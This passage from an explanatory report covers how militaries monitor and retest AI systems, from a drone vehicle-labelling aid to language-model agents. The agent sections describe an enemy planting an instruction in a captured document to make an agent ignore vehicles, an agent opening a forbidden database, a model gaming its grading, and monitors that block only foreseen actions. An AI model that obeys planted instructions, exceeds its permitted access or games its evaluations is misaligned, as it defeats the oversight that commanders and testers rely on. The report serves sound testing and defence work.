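A larger audit is much better at detecting the fall in accuracy, but at five minutes a label, 200 labels take the second team nearly 17 hours, compared with about four hours for 50. Repeating the small audit every week also helps, since the chance of missing the fall three times in a row is under 9 per cent. But if the unit produces 500 labels a week, about 50 more of them will be wrong each week until an audit detects the fall.

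A running total makes better use of the same labels. Dolin and colleagues cite researchers who tracked the inputs of medical AI with a CUSUM chart, which adds up how far each result exceeds an allowance and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. Applied to the audit, the chart would pick up three weeks with seven errors each, even though no single week would trigger the simple rule.

The second team should also sort the errors by condition. In December the aid performs as well over sand and as badly over snow as it did in the trials, and only the proportion of sand to snow has changed. If white lorries were the cause, errors would be concentrated among them in all weathers. The remedy would also differ, because a warning about lorries could go out the same day, while fixing the poor performance over snow requires a better model.

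Dolin and colleagues propose testing first for a change in the data, and measuring performance only if they find one. This reduces labeling, but testing for a change in the right answer also requires labeling, so the unit can't wait for the stability index to show a change before it starts auditing. Auditing only the aid's labels isn't enough, because a tank that the aid overlooked has no label and will never appear in the sample. The team also has to watch some stretches of video in which the aid found nothing.

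Every extra check adds false alarms, just as every extra condition in a trial adds a chance of a misleading result. Dolin and colleagues recommend statistical methods that limit false alarms across many checks. A unit without a statistician could keep the number of checks small and require a second review of any alarm before restricting the system's use.

### Fault reports from users

Analysts will notice some faults that no statistic covers, such as timber lorries that the aid labels as artillery, but getting analysts to report them is harder. In the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe, one participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys or answer only when unhappy. Other participants didn't know where to report a model's odd behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

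The aid could have one button that saves the last 30 seconds of video with the version stamp and the conditions, and sends them to a single named officer. At 8 megabits a second, each report would take up 30 megabytes. The officer should tell the analyst what came of the report, because people stop reporting if nothing seems to happen.

The number of reports is a poor measure of the error rate, because an analyst who believes a wrong label won't report it. A drop in reports could mean that the aid has improved, or that the analysts have stopped looking at it.

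### Why monitoring is harder in war

Civilian monitoring assumes that the correct answer eventually becomes known, as when a bank learns which borrowers defaulted. An analyst may never learn what a vehicle was, so the second team's judgement has to stand in for the correct answer, and it can also be wrong. If that team wrongly marks 5 per cent of the aid's correct labels as errors, the share of October audits that give a false alarm rises from about one in 75 to about one in six. The brigade could also compare the aid's labels with the known positions of its own vehicles. It would know for certain what those vehicles were, but they are different models and their crews may not be hiding.

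Corrections that users make during their work can also be used to check the AI's labels. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, analysts can validate these labels in the system's interface, which could supply far more cases than a weekly audit. But these users see the AI's label first and may be in a hurry. GZERO Media (2026), citing Katrina Manson, reports that the system can now process 5,000 targets a day and that the ability to cross-check is eroding. At 20 seconds each, checking 5,000 targets would take about 28 hours. Carefully checking 50 random targets would probably give a better estimate of the error rate than hastily checking all of them.

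Monitoring is also harder when links are cut. The National Academies observed in 2023 that many commercial tools for maintaining models are built for a constant, fast connection, which isn't assured in most Air Force operations, especially in a conflict. They knew of no off-the-shelf product that met the service's needs. The ground station can calculate the stability index itself and send a few hundred bytes of totals whenever a link is available. The National Academies also expect forward units to need computers and trained staff to retrain and retest models in the field. That would shorten the wait for a repair, but brigades could end up with different versions of the aid, each tested only on the pictures its own unit had.

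Even with a working link, sending everything is impractical. Ten hours of the drone's compressed video come to 36 gigabytes, which would take 80 hours to send at 1 megabit a second. The National Academies describe how some driverless cars record selectively when the AI and the driver disagree. Similarly, the aid could save a clip whenever an analyst overrules a label. Forty such clips of 30 seconds would take less than three hours to send. They would be good for retraining, but they would leave out every case where the analyst and the aid made the same mistake. The unit therefore still needs its random sample, which is small if it consists of still pictures.

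Secrecy limits who can look at the results. Rao and colleagues report that a participant asked how to monitor a system in a secure environment with no outside connection, but they offer no method. The army can run the monitoring tools inside the classified network, and DIU reports a successful demonstration of the Fiddler tool in secure government clouds. The developer's engineers may still be unable to see the pictures that the aid got wrong. Totals without pictures are easier to share, but a table showing that 40 per cent of a unit's pictures now contain snow may reveal where the unit is.

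Unlike a hospital's patients, enemies also change the inputs on purpose, for example by covering tanks with new netting. The stability index won't show this unless netting is one of its groups, and the audit of labels won't show it if the aid draws no box around the tank. The unit can check whether the aid missed tanks that other intelligence had placed under the drone's path, or put captured netting on one of its own vehicles and fly the drone over it. Neither method helps against a trick nobody suspects yet. An enemy might also set off alarms on purpose, for instance with decoys that cause false labels, hoping the unit will switch the aid off. A human should therefore confirm an alarm before the unit takes a drastic step, unless a delay would be more dangerous than losing the system.

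### Results from deployed systems

The US Navy's Project AMMO, which maintains the models that underwater drones use to find mines, is one of the few military examples with published results. According to Verdict (2024), the Navy and DIU began working together in 2022 because of concerns that the models were inaccurate and adapted slowly to enemy action and new environments. Latent AI, one of the project's vendors, quotes DIU's Alex Campbell as saying that the seabed in the Red Sea looks very different from the seabed off Hawaii.

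To update one underwater drone, operators used to have to remove its software and post it to engineers, who returned it six months later, according to Taylor (2024) in *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles*. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that in an exercise in autumn 2023, the Navy cut the time needed to update a model by 97 per cent, from six months to a few days. gCaptain reports that the AI tools also let the Navy use ten fewer sailors on missions, which are now two days shorter. Sailors still review the images that the drones send.

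The Navy has since expanded the project. Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (2026) reports a contract worth up to $99.7 million with Domino Data Lab, whose software lets the Navy monitor how its detection models perform in the field, identify failures and send corrections. A Domino executive said drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz in a week rather than a year.

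These results are good evidence that the Navy can repair a model quickly once it knows something is wrong, but weaker evidence of how well the monitoring works. They don't include how many failures the monitoring caught, how quickly it caught them or how many mines the models missed. Mine-hunting is probably also easier to monitor than drone video, since a mine stays where it is and the Navy can send something to look at it again. Faster updates also leave less time to test each new model before the Navy fields it.

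Medicine has more published methods than the armed forces but little routine practice. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9 per cent of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They describe existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive, so that serious harm may occur before clinicians notice a decline. Hospitals may monitor some of the other tools on their own initiative, but a plan is also no guarantee that anyone carries it out. (Whether military programmes carry out theirs is a question for auditors.)

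Testers can at least check before fielding that a monitor works. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* suggests using simulated shifts to find weaknesses in detection systems. For the aid, testers could feed the ground station a week of recorded video in which the share of snow rises from 5 to 40 per cent, without telling anyone in the unit's headquarters. They could record how long the software takes to raise the alarm, whether the right officer receives it, and how long the analysts' instructions take to change.

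## Deciding when to test again and how much

A monitoring alarm indicates that something has changed, but the unit still has to decide how much new testing the change requires. Repeating every trial after every change would make units wait months for each repair, while repeating none would leave them relying on results for a system they no longer have. Programmes therefore need retest triggers, which are conditions that require new testing before anyone relies on the system again. They should agree on these in advance, because once a repair is ready and a brigade is waiting for it, everyone involved has a reason to call the change minor.

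### Triggers and the tests they require

The cheapest retest is rerunning stored tests by replaying recorded video through the new version. For the vehicle-labelling aid, this takes one night on a computer. For software that steers, testers need a simulator instead. The most expensive retest is a new operational test. The table lists a suggested starting point for each trigger.

| Trigger | Where to start | When to do more |
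|---|---|---|
| New model version | Replay all stored video through the old and new versions, then fly a few checks | Any condition gets worse: fly full trials there |
| New sensor | Fly the old and new cameras over the same vehicles, since the stored video came from the old one | Results differ: repeat the trials in every condition |
| New theatre | Live trials in the new terrain and season | Enemy vehicles or tactics also differ: new operational test |
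| New task, such as ranking targets | New operational test | The task involves a weapon: legal review and perhaps senior approval |
| New user group | Give the new analysts the card and mixed clips | They follow wrong labels more often than earlier users: change the training and repeat |
| Monitoring alarm | Audit more labels in the condition that set it off | The audit confirms the fall: live trials there |
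| Incident | Replay the recording on the version that was running | The cause is unclear, or could affect other conditions: live trials of similar cases |
| Known enemy countermeasure | Try it on friendly vehicles | It works: red-team trials of variations on it |
| Expired evidence | A small set of new flights | Results fall outside the old interval: full trials |

Triggers often come together. If the brigade moves to the forest with a new version and newly trained analysts, three separate small tests could all go well while the combination fails. The new version might make errors in woodland that only experienced analysts would notice. One larger test with the new analysts, in the forest, would be better. (AI agents can also change their behaviour without an update, which none of these triggers would catch.)

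### When old evidence expires

Evidence usually goes out of date because something has changed. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the Department of Defense's general rules for operational testing, requires test organisations to have a way of checking whether later hardware or software changes affect data they have already accepted. Testers can do this quickly if they have recorded what each result depends on. A new camera, for example, puts all the aid's accuracy figures in doubt, but not the finding that analysts understood their card.

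Some changes go unnoticed, such as slow wear in the camera or an enemy's gradual replacement of its lorries. Regularly scheduled tests can help catch these. The right interval depends on how fast conditions change. A year may be reasonable for a desert garrison but far too long at a front where the enemy changes its camouflage every month.

Testers can still use expired evidence by giving old trials less weight, which is one use of the Bayesian methods that the instruction recommends for combining data from successive tests. Suppose they count each of the 600 old desert sightings as a tenth of a new one. The old result of 95 per cent then counts as 57 correct labels out of 60, and its interval widens from 93–96 to 86–98 per cent. Even the lower end is above the brigade's requirement of 85 per cent, so a few new flights may be enough. The weight of a tenth is a judgement, and testers should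 choose it before they see the new results.

### What the American rules require

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) would cover an armed drone that used the aid's model to find targets. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026, which makes the deadline 3 September, and notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Directives*, still showed the January 2023 text in mid-August, and its list of manuals showed no change to DoD Manual 5000.101 in July. Either document may have changed since, so programme offices should check both lists before relying on the details below.

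The 2023 text requires enough testing after any change made since the initial operational test to show that critical safety features haven't got worse. Testers must use automated tools whenever feasible and look for new "operating states" (values of the variables that describe the system's status). The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can require tests of each new or revised state. If the change affects how the system moves from one state to another, the whole system may need another operational test.

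This scheme suits hand-written control software better than learned models. An armed drone might have four states: searching, tracking, attacking and returning. Retraining its classifier could double the number of lorries it mistakes for tanks without adding a state or changing the transitions between states. The general duty to test changes would still apply, but its stated aim in the directive is to protect safety features. A programme office could therefore meet this duty without measuring accuracy in each condition, unless it counted accurate identification as a safety feature.

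Some changes also require new approval from three senior officials, before formal development and again before fielding. This applies when the algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially and take the weapon outside what the officials approved. Many weapons are exempt from this senior review, including semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Commanders need approval to use an exempt weapon in a way the exemption doesn't cover, so a new task can require a review even if the software hasn't changed. In an urgent case the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review, but the waiver clause doesn't cover the testing rules.

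The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing covers decision aids as well as weapons. It requires the programme manager to write down the criteria that will trigger new testing and reporting after fielding. The test strategy must list the measures that testers will have to repeat as sensors, data feeds and threats change. Test plans must also specify how often developers retrain the models, what regression tests follow (reruns to check whether anything has got worse), and how changes in performance relate to earlier tests.

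The manual sets no thresholds for retesting, so one programme could require new test flights after performance falls by two percentage points and another only after it falls by ten, and both would comply. That flexibility is reasonable for a rule that covers everything from maintenance software to missiles, but the quality of retesting then depends on the criteria each programme writes for itself.

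### How many trials are enough

For functions that should almost never fail, testers often plan for a series of trials with no failures. Suppose an armed drone has to break off an attack when its operator orders it to. If the drone obeys with probability *R*, the chance that it obeys *n* times in a row is *R*ⁿ. To claim a success rate of at least *R* with confidence *C*, testers need enough trials that a drone at exactly that rate would pass them all with a probability of no more than 1 − *C*. Solving *R*ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C* for *n* gives

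*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(*R*).

| Required success rate | Confidence | Trials, all successful | Days at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 45 | 5 |
| 99% | 95% | 299 | 30 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 2,995 | 300 |

If each trial used up a target costing $50,000, the trials in the second row would cost about $15 million. These figures are for one set of conditions, so separate proof for day, dusk and night would require three times as many trials.

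The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that the chance of success is the same in each, and that they resemble the missions on which units will use the system. Learned models are most likely to violate the last two assumptions. A drone that carried out every order by day but only half its orders at dusk would pass 299 daylight trials. If a tenth of its missions took place at dusk, it would still fail to carry out one order in 20.

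Testers must also fix the number of trials in advance. Showing 95 per cent success at 90 per cent confidence takes 45 trials if no failures are allowed and 77 if one is allowed. If a team plans 45 trials, sees one failure and only then extends the series to 77, a drone with a true success rate of 95 per cent has about a 15 per cent chance of passing, above the 10 per cent limit that 90 per cent confidence requires.

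The formula doesn't help with the aid's labels, because software that gets one in 20 wrong is unlikely to get 45 in a row right. Testers should instead estimate an error rate and an interval for the labels in each condition.

Strictly, the count of trials starts again with every new version. A programme that updates its model every month can't spend 30 days of each month on live trials. If the code is isolated well enough for testers to show that the new classifier can't affect the order to break off, the earlier 299 trials still count. Otherwise, testers have to rely more on simulation and replay, and accept a weaker claim.

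### Why a better average can be a worse update

An update can make analysts' knowledge of a system's errors out of date. For example, analysts who know that the system mistakes long timber lorries for artillery will check artillery labels carefully and accept most others at a glance, even if the update has changed which labels are likely to be wrong.

Suppose the developer retrains the aid, and testers replay the 600 desert sightings through both versions. Version 3.1 made 30 errors. The new version, 3.3, corrects 18 of them but mislabels 12 vehicles that 3.1 had labelled correctly. Analysts catch 80 per cent of the familiar errors, because they know where to look, but only 10 per cent of the new ones.

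| | Version 3.1 | Version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels correct | 570 (95%) | 576 (96%) |
| Familiar errors | 30 | 12 |
| New errors | 0 | 12 |
| Errors that analysts catch | 24 | 11 |
| **Errors that reach headquarters** | **6** | **13** |

The aid has improved by a percentage point, but headquarters receives twice as many false reports. The improvement is also doubtful, because if the two versions were equally good, 30 changed labels would split 18 to 12 or more unevenly about 36 per cent of the time.

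Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this effect in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. They paid online workers to judge over many rounds whether objects were defective. In each round a worker could accept an AI's recommendation or do the work without it, and could gradually learn which kinds of object the AI got wrong. Partway through, the researchers raised the AI's accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent. The workers and AI together then did worse if the new AI made errors on objects that the old one had handled correctly, and better if the update added no new kinds of error. The mechanism probably carries over to analysts, but the size of the effect may not, because the task was simpler than identifying a tank from the air and the AI's errors followed a neat pattern.

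Bansal and colleagues also proposed a compatibility score, which is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version still gets right. Version 3.3 scores 558 out of 570, or 98 per cent, but the number of reports at headquarters shows that a high score is not enough. Testers also need to look at which cases changed and whether users would notice the errors. On three datasets about reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk, the researchers found that retraining on more data could still produce many new errors. They showed that developers can reduce these errors by penalising them during training, though this usually lowers accuracy somewhat.

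Later researchers call these new errors "negative flips". In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), Yan and colleagues reduced them in image classifiers by giving extra weight during training to examples that the old model had got right. In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff and colleagues used an extra trained component to remove up to 40 per cent of the negative flips between two generations of Meta's Llama language models. Even in that best case, more than half remained, so testers can't leave the problem to the developer.

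When testers replay stored video through both versions, they should list every label that went from right to wrong. Analysts need a description of these new errors before the update arrives, because a warning such as "version 3.3 may mislabel fuel tankers as artillery" will help them more than a new average accuracy score. For a large update, testers could also have ten analysts work through clips with the new version to see whether they notice its errors.

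### Change plans approved in advance

American medical regulators face a similar problem with AI devices that their makers keep improving. In 2022 Congress allowed makers to submit a "predetermined change control plan" with their application for a device. Under guidance that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised in December 2024, the plan should describe the planned changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new application, as long as each one passes the tests in the protocol. A change outside the plan generally needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

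A plan for the aid might let the developer retrain the model on more snow pictures, with the same six labels and the same camera. The new version would be tested on pictures the developer hasn't seen. It would have to get at least 85 per cent of labels right in every condition already in the operating envelope, and make no more than five new errors among the 600 desert sightings. Version 3.3 would fail because it made 12 new errors. The plan would exclude new labels and any connection to target-ranking software.

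Directive 3000.09 seems to allow something similar for weapons. A modified weapon needs a new senior review only if it differs so substantially that it falls outside what the officials approved, so they could include specified kinds of retraining in the original approval. The directive also requires proof, before fielding, that developers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and a plan agreed in advance would help them do so.

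Three possible changes to an armed drone show what such a plan could cover. Retraining the drone to recognise the same tanks in snow fits well, because the test can be specified beforehand. Adapting it to new enemy netting fits less well. Officials could approve the procedure in advance, including a red-team trial, but nobody can set the pass mark for a countermeasure they haven't seen, and a substantial change in expected countermeasures may itself require a new review. Adding a new type of target doesn't fit, because it changes whom or what the weapon may attack. The directive requires a legal review of intended modifications in any case.

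Medicine has no enemy to contend with, and it also has a regulator that is independent of the company that wants the change. A military plan would need an independent test agency to hold the test data and judge the results.

Performance can also decline gradually. If a plan allows each update to lose one percentage point in a given condition, ten updates could lower the aid's performance over desert from 95 to 85 per cent without breaking the rule. Testers should therefore compare each version with the one officials first approved, as well as with the previous one. With that safeguard, change plans seem well suited to decision aids and to narrow repairs in weapons, though there is little evidence yet from military use.

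### The cost of fixing things late

Delay also causes problems, because units have to use the faulty version or go without the system while testers examine a repair. The Navy can now retrain its mine-hunting models in days, so a month of live trials would take far longer than the repair.

Suppose a repair to the aid would prevent 20 false reports a day if it works, but cause 60 extra a day if it contains a hidden fault. A full test takes ten days and would find the fault, after which the unit would revert to the old version. A one-day replay of stored video would catch two-thirds of such faults. The table compares the expected number of false reports over the ten days with the number if the unit waits for the full test.

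| | 1 repair in 10 is faulty | 3 repairs in 10 are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Field at once, test meanwhile | 120 fewer | 40 more |
| Replay for a day, then field and test meanwhile | 144 fewer | 72 fewer |

The replay gives the best result in both cases because it removes most of the risk with a tenth of the delay. A programme with records of past updates can estimate its own share of faulty repairs, and a programme with many bad updates should wait longer. Automation makes the early check less work. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* reports that a new Pentagon instruction connects operational evaluation to the automated pipelines that build and deliver software, so stored tests could run on every new version.

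For counter-drone weapons, the Pentagon has recently given more weight to the risk of delay. Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 that tells commanders to weigh the risk of waiting alongside the risk of using the weapon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Approvers must reuse other services' test results and issue temporary approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

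The memorandum also bars the services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk", according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. That rule is sensible for a gun whose parts haven't changed. For a weapon with a learned model, the rule's effect depends largely on whether officials count retraining as a material change. They should presume it is one until a replay shows otherwise, since nobody can tell from the size of an update how much the model's behaviour has changed.

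Temporary approval is also easier to justify when a system's errors can be corrected. The calculation above treats every false report from the aid as equally bad, and an analyst can correct a false report an hour later. If a hidden fault could make a weapon fire on friendly troops, one such event might outweigh hundreds of prevented errors. In that case, the unit could field the repair for searching and tracking but keep the attack function switched off until the full test is complete.

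## Applying these steps to general-purpose models and AI agents

The vehicle-labelling aid does one task, takes one kind of input and changes only when its developer updates it. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can summarise a report, write code or suggest a plan, and the buyer often doesn't decide in advance which of these it will do. An AI agent combines a model with tools, memory and a control loop, so it can carry out a task in many steps that it chooses itself. Armed forces now use both. The methods described so far still help, but several give weaker results.

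American testers have little official guidance for such systems. The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and as of July 2026 the official list of manuals showed no change to it. *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026), a newer Department of War manual in the same series, covers cyber testing. The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, published a GenAI Toolkit with 33 additional tools and a guide to deciding whether a project needs generative AI. The toolkit is advice for project teams rather than a manual for operational tests.

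### What the armed forces already use

GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's portal to commercial language models for unclassified work. More than 1.7 million of the department's roughly three million people used it in its first nine months, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. Much of the work is paperwork. In *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*, Rogelberg (2026) quotes the department's chief technology officer as saying AI can draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. Rogelberg notes, however, that the quality of the results is still in doubt.

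Staff also build their own agents on the portal. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports more than 100,000 of them by July 2026, and *Pentagon workers increasingly rely on autonomous AI agents* (Williams) reports about 25,000 sessions a day. The average agent therefore runs about once every four days, so there is little record of how well it works. Testing each one for a single working day would take one tester more than 450 years. The department could reasonably skip individual tests for most of these office tools, as long as somebody identifies the few that do more serious work.

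The Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced in June 2026, is much closer to combat. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the network's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options within seconds. The department promises rigorous testing and says the network doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. However, a commander can choose only among the options on the screen, so tests should also measure how often the agents leave out a good one. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports that an intelligence security official outside the programme called it a major challenge to keep track of how every agent performs.

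A commentary in War on the Rocks reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. The commentary gives no error rate for this work. Maven's public accuracy figures are for object recognition, so they are little guide to how well a language model ranks targets. After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use, the Pentagon expanded the list of AI vendors for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Replacing one vendor's model with another's is a larger change than an ordinary update, and test results for the first model don't apply to the second.

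#### The 30-day rule

In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) told its AI office to arrange deliveries so that units can have the latest models within 30 days of public release. It made this a primary criterion for buying models. The department also asserted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (an aligned model does what its users and developers intend). It listed testing among the possible "blockers" and set up a board that can waive some requirements.

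Practice has been slower so far. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to appear on GenAI.mil in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Admitting a new vendor probably takes longer than updating a model from an approved one, so later releases may take closer to 30 days. If only four of the eight vendors each released a model every three months, testers would receive a new one about every three weeks.

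### Where the steps strain

Suppose the brigade connects the labelling aid to an agent. The agent reads the labels, searches an intelligence database, can request another drone pass, and drafts a report for an analyst to check.

A requirement that the agent "supports the analyst" would be untestable. A better one would name the task, the time allowed, the databases the agent may open and the share of reports that must be correct. It also has to cover how the agent reaches its answer. For example, the agent might draft nine correct reports in ten trial runs, but open a forbidden database while drafting two of those nine. Only seven runs would then be acceptable, but a test that checked only the reports would accept all nine.

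Keeping test data from the developer is harder than it was for the aid. Developers train language models on huge collections of text that they rarely describe in detail, so outsiders can't check whether the text includes any of the test cases. Testers therefore need new, unpublished cases.

Performance also varies greatly between tasks. The War on the Rocks commentary cites a benchmark on which leading models invented answers to roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions, and to up to 94 per cent of questions about things that don't exist. Newer models may do much better, but a good score for summarising documents wouldn't show that the agent can correctly identify a tank's unit for the brigade.

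An agent's errors can accumulate over a long task. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and failures are independent, a task of 50 steps succeeds only about 60 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰). In practice, an early mistake may cause later ones, or the agent may correct it, so testers can't work out the reliability of a task from that of its steps. They have to run whole tasks many times.

Scoring the runs can take longer than running them. If testers try 200 tasks five times each and an expert needs 15 minutes to read what the agent did in each run, the 1,000 runs take 250 hours to score. Two experts could finish in just over three weeks, which fits within 30 days, but only for one agent and one model.

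### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines how much confidence current test methods can justify in agents that support commanders. The researchers screened 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They then identified eight assumptions about the system under test that these practices rely on, all of which agents weaken. The table applies these assumptions to the two examples.

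| Assumption | The labelling aid | An agent |
|---|---|---|
| Testers can sort possible behaviour into groups and sample each | It has six labels | It invents its own sequences of actions |
| Testers can specify the inputs | Pictures come from one camera | It chooses which sources to consult |
| The system's connections are fixed | It has a camera and a ground station | Units add tools and further agents after approval |
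| Repeated trials come from a stable process | It mostly repeats its labels | A small early difference can change every later step |
| Evidence stays current until somebody declares a change | Only an update changes the model | Its memory changes it every day |
| The objective is fixed | It labels vehicles | It reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Tests of the parts help predict the whole | Mostly, though a new detector can upset the classifier | Agents pass one another free text that nobody specified |
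| A person can supervise it | An analyst can check each label | It may act faster than anyone can follow |

The first assumption fails in one of the paper's scenarios, where an agent recommends how to move units around a theatre. It proposes transferring a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorted actions by type would put both under "reassign a unit" and might sample only the harmless one.

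Inputs are also a security problem, because a language model can follow retrieved text as if it were an instruction. An enemy who expects the brigade's agent to read captured documents could plant one containing an instruction to ignore vehicles on the northern road, and no check of the document's format would catch it.

The seventh assumption matters most for teams of agents. In another scenario, one agent plans supplies, a second plans strikes and a third plans intelligence collection. Each plan is sound on its own, but the plans are based on different positions for the same forces. The contradiction appears only when a coordinating agent combines them. Staff officers might once have exposed it by talking to each other, but they are no longer involved.

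Supervision is hard to measure even when a person approves every action. An officer may accept 99 per cent of an agent's recommendations because the agent is excellent or because the officer has stopped reading them. Richard and colleagues therefore want units to record which recommendations officers reject and why.

If these assumptions fail, testers can follow every procedure and still have little reason to expect the fielded agent to behave like the one they tested. In an assurance case, there might be nothing wrong with the claim or the evidence, but the argument connecting them would be wrong.

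### How memory changes a tested agent

In the paper's first scenario, an agent maintains a naval task group's shared picture of its surroundings. The agent combines radar, airborne surveillance, sonar and allied reports, decides which source to consult next, and carries the picture over from one watch to the next. The contact, runs and results in the rest of this example are invented.

Suppose testers approve the agent after trials that all began with an empty memory. On its first Monday at sea, radar picks up a slow vessel without a transponder near some fishing grounds. The agent infers that this is a fishing boat and stores the note "contact 41: fishing boat", without recording that it was a guess. The next officer on watch reads the note as an observation. On Tuesday the patrol aircraft can look at only a few contacts. The agent leaves out contact 41 because its identity seems settled,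 and so doesn't collect the evidence that could correct its guess. The screen still shows contact 41 as a fishing boat when the vessel turns towards the task group on Thursday.

A copy of the agent with an empty memory might have marked the vessel as unknown and asked the aircraft to look. But the model, instructions and software are the same as in the trials, so a retest trigger based on version numbers would not go off.

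Testers could detect the change by keeping a frozen copy of the agent with the memory it had at approval. They would run the frozen and fielded copies 20 times each on Thursday's inputs, because single runs vary. If the frozen copy requests a look at the vessel in 18 runs and the fielded copy in only six, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times. They could then delete the fielded copy's stored notes one at a time and repeat the runs. If its requests return to about 18 when the note on contact 41 is deleted, that note is the likely cause.

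Correcting the note wouldn't be enough, because the agent may already have used it in a daily summary or sent it to an allied ship. Wiping the memory at every watch would restore the system the testers approved, but the navy wanted an agent that remembers. A better design would store each note with its source and time, mark it as an observation or an inference, and let inferences expire unless new evidence supports them. Richard and colleagues report that developers seldom record where stored items came from. The problem extends beyond ships, since Grok for Government offers staff "persistent projects" on GenAI.mil.

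### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record doesn't support a broad claim such as "this agent is reliable". They propose ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support as methods improve. The table lists them in plain terms.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is dependable in a stated role and context | Scenarios sampled from declared conditions, as for driverless cars | A battlefield is harder to describe than a road, and the enemy changes it |
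| Testers can recognise a bad plan behind a good answer | Grading of each step | Slow for people; AI judges make mistakes |
| Software checks dangerous actions before they happen | Precise rules that block a forbidden action | A commander's goal is vaguer than a rule |
| Testers can tell a real change from ordinary variation | Repeated runs from the same starting memory | A baseline that adapts can absorb slow decline |
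| Testers can find the cause of a change | Logs, replay and edited memories | Logs show what the agent used, not what changed its behaviour |
| Corrections reach everything that depends on an error | Tracing of every copy and summary | Harm may come before the last copy changes |
| Testers can measure how a team differs from its parts | The same tasks with different team structures | Too many combinations to try |
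| Testers can observe messages between agents | Deliberately distorted messages | Standards for handing over tasks are still new |
| Testers can trace an error through the team | Known faults, planted on purpose | Checks catch malformed messages better than plausible wrong ones |
| Testers can detect behaviour that only the team shows | Monitoring of tool use and coordination | Nobody has validated the alarm levels |

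The third claim looks the most useful in the short term, because software can enforce it regardless of how the agent reasons. For example, a checker could stop the brigade's agent from opening any database that isn't on its list. The checker does the same job as the runtime monitor on a drone and has the same weakness, since it blocks only actions that someone thought to forbid.

Evidence about single agents is a poor guide to how teams of agents behave. In one experiment the paper cites, an attacker got unsafe output 43 per cent of the time by combining two models that each complied less than 3 per cent of the time when used alone. Teams are also hard to measure. The paper cites a finding that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents had effects smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, so a tester might not be able to tell whether a new design had helped.

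None of the ten claims covers supervision, which is a serious gap because the promises about the Agent Network depend on commanders' judgement. Gathering evidence on supervision requires experiments with people, and testers can't judge whether an officer relies on an agent appropriately until they have measured how the agent behaves. It is also unclear how large a change in behaviour should trigger a retest.

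The paper's conclusions rest on documents and about a dozen interviews with experts from the researchers' own network, not on trials of military agents. Classified programmes may have solved some of these problems, and many of the proposed methods come from recent papers and are untested in a command post. The paper is therefore more useful for planning the arguments a test report needs than for estimating how often agents fail.

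### What a developer's system card leaves out

Developers of leading models usually publish a long report, often called a system card, with each major release. It typically gives scores on standard tests, describes attempts to misuse the model or make it misbehave, and explains the safeguards. Military testers can use these reports to decide where to look for problems. For example, if a card reports that the model sometimes tried to game its grading during training, testers should check that an agent built on the model earns its scores by doing the tasks as intended.

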